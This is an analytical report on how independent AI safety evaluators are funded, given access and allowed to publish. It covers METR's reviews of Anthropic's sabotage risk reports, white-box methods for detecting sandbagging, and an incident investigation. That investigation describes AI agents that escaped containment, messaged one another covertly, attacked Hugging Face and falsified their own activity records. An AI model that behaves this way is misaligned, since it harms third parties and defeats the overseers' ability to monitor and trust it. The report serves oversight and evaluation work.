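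Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That lowered the interest rate issuers paid by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, a saving of about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. This distortion is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, which suggests that reputation can help limit bias. But the increase appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or with weaker credit quality.

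A defender of the agencies could argue that Standard & Poor's had been too harsh before 1974 and that Moody's was right all along. The study cannot rule this out directly because it measures generosity, not accuracy, but an honest correction would probably not have favoured the customers who paid most. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) goes further and argues that the issuer-pays model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Its main evidence is that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This shows that the agencies put securities in roughly the right order, but raising every grade by one notch would not change that order, so ratings can be both informative and inflated.

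Changing who pays for ratings also changes the direction of the bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Fazeli suggests that investors wanted those bonds and that better ratings helped them avoid the capital requirements regulators had tied to ratings. Ownership can also bias ratings. Two shareholders together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010, and *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of firms in which those shareholders had invested more favourably than Standard & Poor's did.

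### What carries over to AI

Like Gujarat's plants, AI developers choose their evaluators, often pay them, and have an interest in whether the result falls above or below a threshold. A regulator at least set the plants' limits, whereas AI developers mostly set their own thresholds.

An AI evaluator is probably in a weaker bargaining position than a pollution auditor. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year out of hundreds. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that falls out with Anthropic or OpenAI loses a large share of the models it exists to study.

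However, the Gujarat figures describe small private firms competing on price. Large institutions, mostly nonprofits, audited the state's biggest plants. Duflo and colleagues suspected that these institutions had less reason to distort their results because they cared more about their reputations, but had no data to test this. METR resembles those institutions more than it does the small firms, and it would be unreasonable to assume that 29% of its reports are false.

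The method of detecting cheating is the part that carries over least to AI evaluation. The auditors and the people who rechecked their work used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between two readings of the same chimney was a sign of cheating. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model because one built a better harness. Duflo and colleagues also had hundreds of readings, so they could see them bunched suspiciously below a limit. Developers commission so few major assessments that findings could become heavily biased before any statistician could detect it. The studies of auditors and rating agencies therefore give good reason to expect some bias in AI evaluation, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

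### How evaluators are funded

OpenAI says that its compensation for outside assessors, whether money or free use of its models, never depends on their results. This rule is worthwhile because it stops OpenAI from buying a particular answer, but an assessor's chance of getting future work can still depend heavily on its results, even when the present fee is fixed. OpenAI has also funded tests, including FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built.

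METR's donations avoid this problem, but its free use of models does not avoid it entirely. METR says this free use is significant and supports research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the developers are subsidising its general work. If one of them stopped, METR could probably use donations to buy what it needed, at least for public models. Donations cannot buy access to unreleased models, so METR depends on developers much more for that access than for free use.

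Government funding removes the company's influence over the evaluator but gives some of that influence to a government agency. METR gets only a small part of its income from its contract with the European AI Office. An evaluator that depended on such contracts would be independent of developers, but might find it awkward to contradict the government that renewed them.

The Moody's study suggests asking what else Vals AI's investors own. A fund with stakes in both a tester and a developer on its leaderboard would be in much the same position as Moody's two big shareholders. This possibility is a reason for commercial testers to publish lists of their shareholders, but it is not evidence that Vals AI has favoured anyone.

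### Dependence without payment

METR's early 2026 pilot shows how much an evaluator can depend on companies that pay it nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a public report covering all four, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May.

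None of the companies in METR's pilot had a right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

If a fifth company had joined the pilot, read its private report and left, readers would not have known. Nothing indicates that this happened, but the option to leave may have mattered even though these four companies stayed. Whenever METR and a company disagreed in the early stages, both knew that the company could withdraw without embarrassment and that METR would lose one of its four participants.

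METR acknowledges that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

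METR stands by its conclusions, and there is nothing wrong with dropping a claim it can't defend. But evaluators decide how hard to work on a claim before they know whether it will hold up, and one with no relationship to protect might have spent another week turning a shaky criticism into a solid one. Outsiders can't tell how often METR dropped a criticism that more work would have made solid, and METR's own staff may not know either. The admission directly supports premises 1 and 2 of the argument, with access in place of money, and an honest evaluator is unlikely to come much closer to admitting drift.

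### Checking the developers' own reports

If dependence on access made METR timid, its reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models ought to show it.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first in the series, Anthropic researchers Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low, though not negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. They published it alongside an internal review and one from METR. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts, interviewed key employees and asked whether any staff had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 might be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not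 reveal, although METR thought this unlikely.

An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic improved its report in response to the draft. Reviews are meant to prompt such improvements, but the public then read METR's verdict on a report it had helped to improve. A company can look better by fixing problems before the reviewer publishes its criticism. METR partly addressed this by publishing the earlier totals in a footnote.

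METR's later practice was better because it let readers see what Anthropic had changed after the first examination. In March 2026, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one covering the report as of 11 February and the other covering a revision it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences.

METR used the same two-version format in May for its harshest verdict up to then. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model, and METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".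 METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Its updated review, which took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, again found the support inadequate. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument didn't establish it, and a company that does this once may do it again when its conclusion is wrong.

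In the August 2026 report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached a threshold it had set, at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR reviewed two sections of this report, on 20 October and 5 November, and in the later review found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. By then METR had spent about 11 weeks on the company's internal data for a separate study, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

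METR's verdicts became tougher over thirteen months, while Anthropic gave it more access. This is evidence against a simple version of the drift argument, that verdicts soften as a relationship lengthens, and it counts in favour of both organisations.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. All these reviews concern one company, which invited them, and a developer that punished criticism would presumably not have asked for a second review. The November finding was also only partly unwelcome. It contradicted Anthropic's safety report, but it also publicized the rapid advance of the company's technology just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The evidence would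 be stronger if a developer invited reviewers back after their findings had prevented a product launch.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes the results, which the companies published on 27 August. Both switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with testing. They looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that might undermine oversight.

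Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own models. It reported some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at giving instructions the proper priority, but less good at resisting attempts to talk them out of their training. They did very well on some tests for scheming and very badly on others.

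Anthropic and OpenAI's testing of each other's models falls somewhere between self-assessment and outside evaluation. Neither company depends on the other for income, and both have expertise and computing power that most outsiders lack. A rival has an interest in finding fault, which makes Anthropic's praise for o3 more believable than the same praise from OpenAI would have been. But each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, so both had a reason to be polite. They also share an interest in persuading governments that the industry can regulate itself. The tests covered models that customers were already using, and by the time the results appeared, each company had released a newer one that it said was better. Mutual testing of unreleased models would be more useful, but each company would have to show a competitor its next product.

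### Remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the industry's Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money. On these figures, two or three large contributors could give as much in a year as METR raised in six months ($71 million).

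The proposal is right to treat control over the money as a bigger problem than its source. Gujarat adopted the trial's reforms statewide in 2015, and J-PAL notes that plants there still pay for their audits, at a fixed price. Plants no longer choose their auditors, because software assigns them at random, and neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the assignment.

A voluntary fund would lack the enforcement power behind Gujarat's audit system. A Gujarat plant that refused an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although many plants failed to submit one and went unpunished. An AI company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could stop contributing, or keep paying but decline to share its model. A compulsory levy would stop companies from withdrawing their money, but only a duty to grant access would stop them from withholding their models.

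Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because there are so few evaluators and they specialise. A lottery that assigned virologists to test a model for scheming would lead to a poor evaluation. A lottery among the two or three groups competent in each subject would still help, because the developer could no longer pick the most lenient one. Where only one group is competent, an outside body could instead randomly choose which of the developer's safety claims that group examines. The developer would then have to prepare every claim as if it were going to be checked.

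Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. The evidence from Gujarat is discouraging, because a three-year limit was already in force there when nearly a third of reports were false. An auditor who must leave one client still has to please the next, and the next client can see how the auditor treated the previous one.

Rechecks by a second evaluator look more promising, though rechecking 20% of AI assessments would not be enough. A Gujarat team with 15 plants made 45 visits a year, so if each visit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the team had about a 0.004% chance of going the whole year without a recheck. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that carried out four major assessments a year would have a 41% chance. The second evaluator would have to repeat about 44% of the assessments to raise the chance of at least one recheck a year to 90%.

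Having a second team repeat an assessment would be expensive, since the work can take weeks and the team would need the same access as the first. It would be cheaper for the developer to keep the test transcripts and the exact model, so that a second evaluator could rescore the transcripts and rerun a sample of the tests. The two teams would sometimes disagree for honest reasons, and whoever ran the scheme would have to avoid punishing an evaluator merely for being better at the job. Duflo and colleagues warn that the fewer rechecks there are, the easier it becomes to bribe the person who does them. In AI, that person would probably come from the same small group of organisations as the first evaluator, and might be hoping for an invitation from the same developer.

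## Access to models, systems and staff

Even an independent evaluator can miss a dangerous capability, because the developer decides how much the evaluator sees. "Access" can mean a week of sending prompts to a model or several months of working in the developer's office. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has.

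Model access, documentation and time rarely substitute for one another. An evaluator that receives detailed training records four days before its report is due won't get through them. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is hard to find by sending prompts alone, however much documentation the evaluator has. Deeper access to the model can partly make up for a shortage of time, because it can produce more consistent results from fewer runs.

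Time is often evaluators' scarcest resource. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no company that gave external evaluators more than 20 business days.

### A dangerous skill at three levels of access

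The same paper proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose a model has an undiscovered skill at attacking the control system of a water-treatment plant. The attack takes ten steps, and one mistake ends it. With ordinary prompting, the model gets each step right 60% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

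At AL1 the evaluator has black-box access, so it can send prompts and read answers but can't look inside the model. Unlike a customer, it can also use versions of the model that don't refuse requests, read the model's raw reasoning, and switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. The developer also provides the model's standing instructions, a list of its safeguards and a general description of its training topics. The evaluator can then find out whether the model does something dangerous when asked in the ways the evaluator thought of. If the evaluator runs the water attack 50 times, there is a 74% chance that every attempt fails, in which case it will probably report that the model can't carry out the attack. A more careful evaluator would test each step separately and notice the 60%, but wouldn't know how much a little extra training would add.

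AL2, or grey-box access, lets the evaluator train the model further on its own data. The evaluator also sees the probability the model gave to each word it might have written, and the developer describes its own tests in detail. In the example, the evaluator notices that when the model got a step wrong, it had often given the right step nearly as high a probability. The evaluator trains the model on practice exercises, and success on each step rises to 95%. The whole attack now works about 60% of the time, even though the model passed the AL1 test. This shows what somebody could do with the model after modest effort. The evaluator may still choose poor exercises, though, and it can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

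Suppose the model had stayed at 60% a step even after the training, because it recognised the exercises as a test and held back. An evaluator with AL3, or white-box access, can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and train a detector to look for signs of concealment. The evaluator can also alter those numbers and see whether performance jumps. The developer supplies its full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data, so the evaluator can check how much text about water plants the model was trained on. A detector can raise false alarms, and finding nothing doesn't prove that the model was trying. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering hidden behaviour in open models, but that as of January no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed one.

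They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. But my water-plant model would look like a minor update to anyone who had tested it only at AL1, so a developer that follows this advice needs a way to notice when its first guess about the risk was wrong.

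### From testing a model to examining a company

Even with AL3, an evaluator would not learn whether the developer's staff would notice if a model misbehaved while working inside the company. That depends on which tools the company gives its AI agents, who monitors them and what happens when an alarm goes off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that outsiders work inside the developer with access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks.

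METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 shows why this might help. METR described one flaw it found in the monitoring of internal agents as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of METR identifying it. A remote tester would probably have missed both problems, even with a perfect copy of the model.

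The September paper lists seven things for the developer and the assessors to agree on: what the assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect each side, what they publish, and whom they tell if something is seriously wrong. The paper recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls that restrain them, and the alignment of the models, including during training. Assessors should be able to test systems, question staff and read internal records, so that they can check each source against the others. For example, a policy document may describe a monitor as covering everything, an engineer may mention a gap, and a test can show whether the gap exists. If the developer refuses a request for information, it should give the assessors a specific reason.

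Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with closer investigations after serious incidents. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but it ends on the agreed day even if the assessors have just found something. A company that decides when to invite assessors may choose a time when it expects good news, and if everyone knows the date, staff can make things look better beforehand. Unannounced visits avoid these problems but can disrupt work and are hard to arrange securely. Assessors who are always present may become too friendly with the people they assess, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

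Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body. The paper says the worst unresolved cases should ideally be reported to a government body, but that this may be difficult to arrange while assessments remain voluntary.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps staff permanently on site at banks with assets over $500 billion. American slaughterhouses can't work on meat for human consumption unless a federal inspector is present.

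These industries also take practical steps to reduce the risk that inspectors will carry secrets away. A bank inspected by the European Central Bank gives the inspectors a lockable room, individual workstations and read-only access to its systems. International nuclear inspectors keep to agreed points in a facility, and the inspected country's representatives may accompany them. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

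Anthropic itself compared METR's staff to bank examiners when it gave METR a permanent place in the company in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison describes where the assessors sit well, but not their power. Bank examiners work for a public regulator with legal authority over the bank, which can't send them away after an awkward finding. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and nothing in the arrangement compels Anthropic to act on what METR finds. Calling METR's staff "resident examiners" may therefore lead the public to assume they have powers they lack.

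### Six days at OpenAI

The largest investigation of this kind so far followed an accident in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

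The agreement restricted the investigators to seven questions, mostly about which models were involved, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but had to rely on OpenAI for an account of the company's conduct. METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents to find the cause of such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

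The investigators originally had two days. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full record of the board, which had some 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, submitted on 1 August, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

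On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for sharing much more data. OpenAI preferred that they continue with the data they had, because assembling the rest would take substantial time, but invited them back for 5 and 6 August. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages, identified 15 about the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of those agents. The sample was small, but OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI had also selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the missing 70% may have been different.

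OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simple search that they could understand and check. They already had some of these, but the new set raised their coverage to a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could now reconstruct the order of events properly, and they learned that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications; those they found were all small and obvious. A report written after the planned two days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation twice.

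Six days was still very little time for this much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even at one million tokens each, the roughly 1,300 transcripts would take a person more than thirty years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free access to the model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and so to describe malicious acts too kindly.

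GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because copies of it had taken part in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught it if it had. Using another developer's model for some of the analysis would have been a useful check, although OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

The investigators got a great deal of information, but they had too little time and no access to the model that mattered most. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't test whether the model would do the same thing again. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each set of data, which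 is difficult for an outsider who doesn't know what exists.

The investigators and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of the investigators' report as 91 pages and OpenAI's as 37. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims, so publication on the same day does not mean that one report confirms the other.

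### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside reviewers with ongoing access. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space at the company and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. METR has the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, in the lowest, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's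 promise.

The terms in the table come from reports by Reuters, UA.News and Mowshowitz, and the details of Apollo's contact with staff come from public radio. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Arrangement | Models | Systems and records | Staff contact | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Depends on a narrow brief | Depends on a narrow brief | Not detailed | Review by review |
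| Anthropic, middle tier | Not detailed | More information than the lowest tier | Not detailed | Not detailed |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Similar to risk assessment teams, but no details of architecture | Internal tools, but no customer data or legally privileged material | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Ongoing |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Four months |
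| OpenAI with METR | Checkpoints from one large training run | Samples of training and test activity; monitoring records | Not detailed | No length given |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Selected public and unreleased models | Alignment tests, results and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No length given |

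METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much broader than its arrangements with OpenAI. At Anthropic, METR's staff can follow up on something they hear about without first showing that it belongs to an agreed project. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities only within a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second project at OpenAI, on monitoring, still depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

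OpenAI's terms allow deeper access in some areas, though. Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits, while Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. As of January, no outsider had piloted this kind of white-box work on a closed model. Apollo will examine checkpoints and training data to judge whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. This could reveal behaviour that was visible midway through training but no longer visible by the end. Goodfire's findings, unlike the others', are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

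### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Most of the criticism concerns access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

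The approved list matters because it affects whether assessors speak to the people who know about a problem. Suppose five of 500 employees know that a safety monitor failed for a weekend, and assessors may speak to 20 people. If OpenAI chose the 20 at random, there would be about a 19% chance that they included at least one of the five. OpenAI could make that chance much higher by listing the people closest to the monitor, or much lower by leaving them out. The assessors would have trouble telling which it had done.

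Mowshowitz objects that the projects are short and that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks well of the organisations OpenAI chose.

OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and OpenAI has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

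Ahmad's description seems fair, and an assessor with training checkpoints can discover things that Slack messages would not reveal. But Altman promised employee-like access, and these terms don't provide it. The lack of an industry standard is less of an excuse because "employee-like" isn't a technical term. An employee of a software company can normally read the company's messages and speak to a colleague without asking permission.

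### Three dismissals

Suspicion about OpenAI's commitment grew after it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations.

OpenAI's stated reason, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, was that the employees had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. In their public comments on the new programme, the former employees say the company is retreating from what it had promised outsiders. Mikita Balesni recalled that external auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week Balesni left OpenAI. Balesni asked colleagues why the talks were needed when Altman had already promised so much more, and "nobody had a good answer". Korbak called the September promise "an awkward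 overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since an employee could break a rule about sharing information and also be right that the company was sharing too little. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared and what rules applied. The dismissals probably give other OpenAI employees a strong reason to withhold a document when they are unsure whether it falls within an assessor's brief, and the assessor won't know that it exists. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

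### The case for limits

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. According to an anonymous source quoted by Reuters who is familiar with the labs' past dealings, a recurring problem is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, the exercises that developers use to train models would be valuable to a rival, but they may also teach a model to cheat. A compromise is possible here because training exercises are mainly valuable in bulk. An assessor can check a random sample for bad incentives without taking away much that a competitor could use.

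People who assess several developers may also carry knowledge between them unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor, and point out that an assessor bound by one might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move to a rival directly. A waiting period doesn't help much with METR, which is working inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, though METR could keep separate teams for the two companies. But Charnock and colleagues also recommend rotating assessors so that they don't grow too close to one developer, and with so few qualified people, rotation would tend to send them to that developer's rivals. I can't see how to get the full benefit of both waiting periods and rotation until there are more assessors.

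Evaluators' own security is also a concern. METR set out its approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026, but remote testing often requires a developer to expose credentials for its model over the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be especially dangerous. This is a reason not to give evaluators powerful remote access, and in some ways a reason to have them work on site, where they can use the developer's laptops and leave the data in the building. Working on site doesn't solve the problem completely. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI sent the unfinished draft and some supporting material to the investigators' outside accounts so they could work elsewhere.

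Developers may also worry that a court could demand whatever an assessor writes down. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The assessor can agree to warn the developer of any such demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would have little value.

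Most of these concerns are about information leaving the company, so they justify limits on what assessors take away much more strongly than limits on what they read inside it. Slack is a harder case because its channels mix safety discussions with personal matters and unrelated business plans. OpenAI could still give assessors access to the channels that its safety and monitoring teams use. It has already agreed to show some assessors unreleased models and training data, which would be worth far more to a thief than the messages in those channels.

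## The right to publish, and what redaction does to trust

An evaluator working inside a company can learn a great deal that it is never allowed to disclose. Before the work starts, the contract usually sets what the evaluator can disclose. Companies promise "editorial independence", but the phrase can cover any of four rights: to publish conclusions, to publish the evidence for them, to say that the company removed something, and to say whether the removed material mattered. Saying whether removed material mattered also reveals that something was removed, so the four rights can combine in twelve ways.

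Suppose an evaluator tries ten kinds of attack on the system a developer uses to monitor its AI agents. It catches nine kinds and misses the tenth completely, so the evaluator concludes the monitor isn't good enough. The developer removes the tenth test from the report because describing it would help attackers. The table shows what readers would see and what they could infer.

| The evaluator may publish | It can't mention removals | It can say something was removed | It can also say whether that mattered |
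|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | No report. Most people never learn of the test. | "We tested the monitor and can't publish the results." Readers suspect bad news, but the reason may be harmless. | "The results would change your view of the monitor." Readers can be fairly sure the news is bad. |
| Its conclusion | "The monitor is inadequate." Readers can't distinguish a solid finding from a hunch. | Readers know that some evidence exists, but not whether the verdict depends on it. | Readers know that the verdict depends on evidence they can't see. |
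| The remaining evidence | Nine passed tests. Readers conclude that the monitor works. | Nine passed tests and a gap, which could be a failed test or an engineer's name. | Nine passed tests and a warning not to rely on them. |
| Its conclusion and the remaining evidence | "Inadequate", followed by nine passed tests. The evaluator looks unreasonable. | The gap might explain the verdict. | Readers know that the missing test explains the verdict. |

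The list of nine passed tests with no mention of a gap is the worst result for readers, because it would mislead them more than no report at all, even though every line is true. An evaluator that can publish evidence but can't mention removals may therefore serve readers better by publishing nothing.

### When a company can block a report

Suppose an evaluator calls 90% of safe models safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. A reader thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being safe, and its developer blocks every unfavourable report. A favourable report is three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so seeing one raises the reader's estimate to 75%, the same as if the developer had no veto.

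The veto changes what a reader can infer when no report appears. If the reader knows that an evaluation took place, the missing report raises the chance that the model is unsafe to about 88%. But companies also have honest reasons for secrecy. If this developer also blocks half of its favourable reports to protect trade secrets, the chance rises only to 61%. And if nobody announced the evaluation, the reader doesn't know that a report is missing.

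A veto also lets a developer hire several evaluators and publish only the report it likes best. With three independent evaluators, there is a 66% chance that at least one calls an unsafe model safe. A reader who sees a single favourable report should then be about 60% confident that the model is safe, instead of 75%. All these figures assume that evaluators write the same report whether or not the developer can block it, which is optimistic.

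METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and leave conclusions about safety alone. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. But it added in a footnote that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

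This right may well have covered METR's main conclusion, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR did not trust its own time-horizon measurement of the model, so it based that conclusion partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had suggested that the model was far ahead, and were still private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so.

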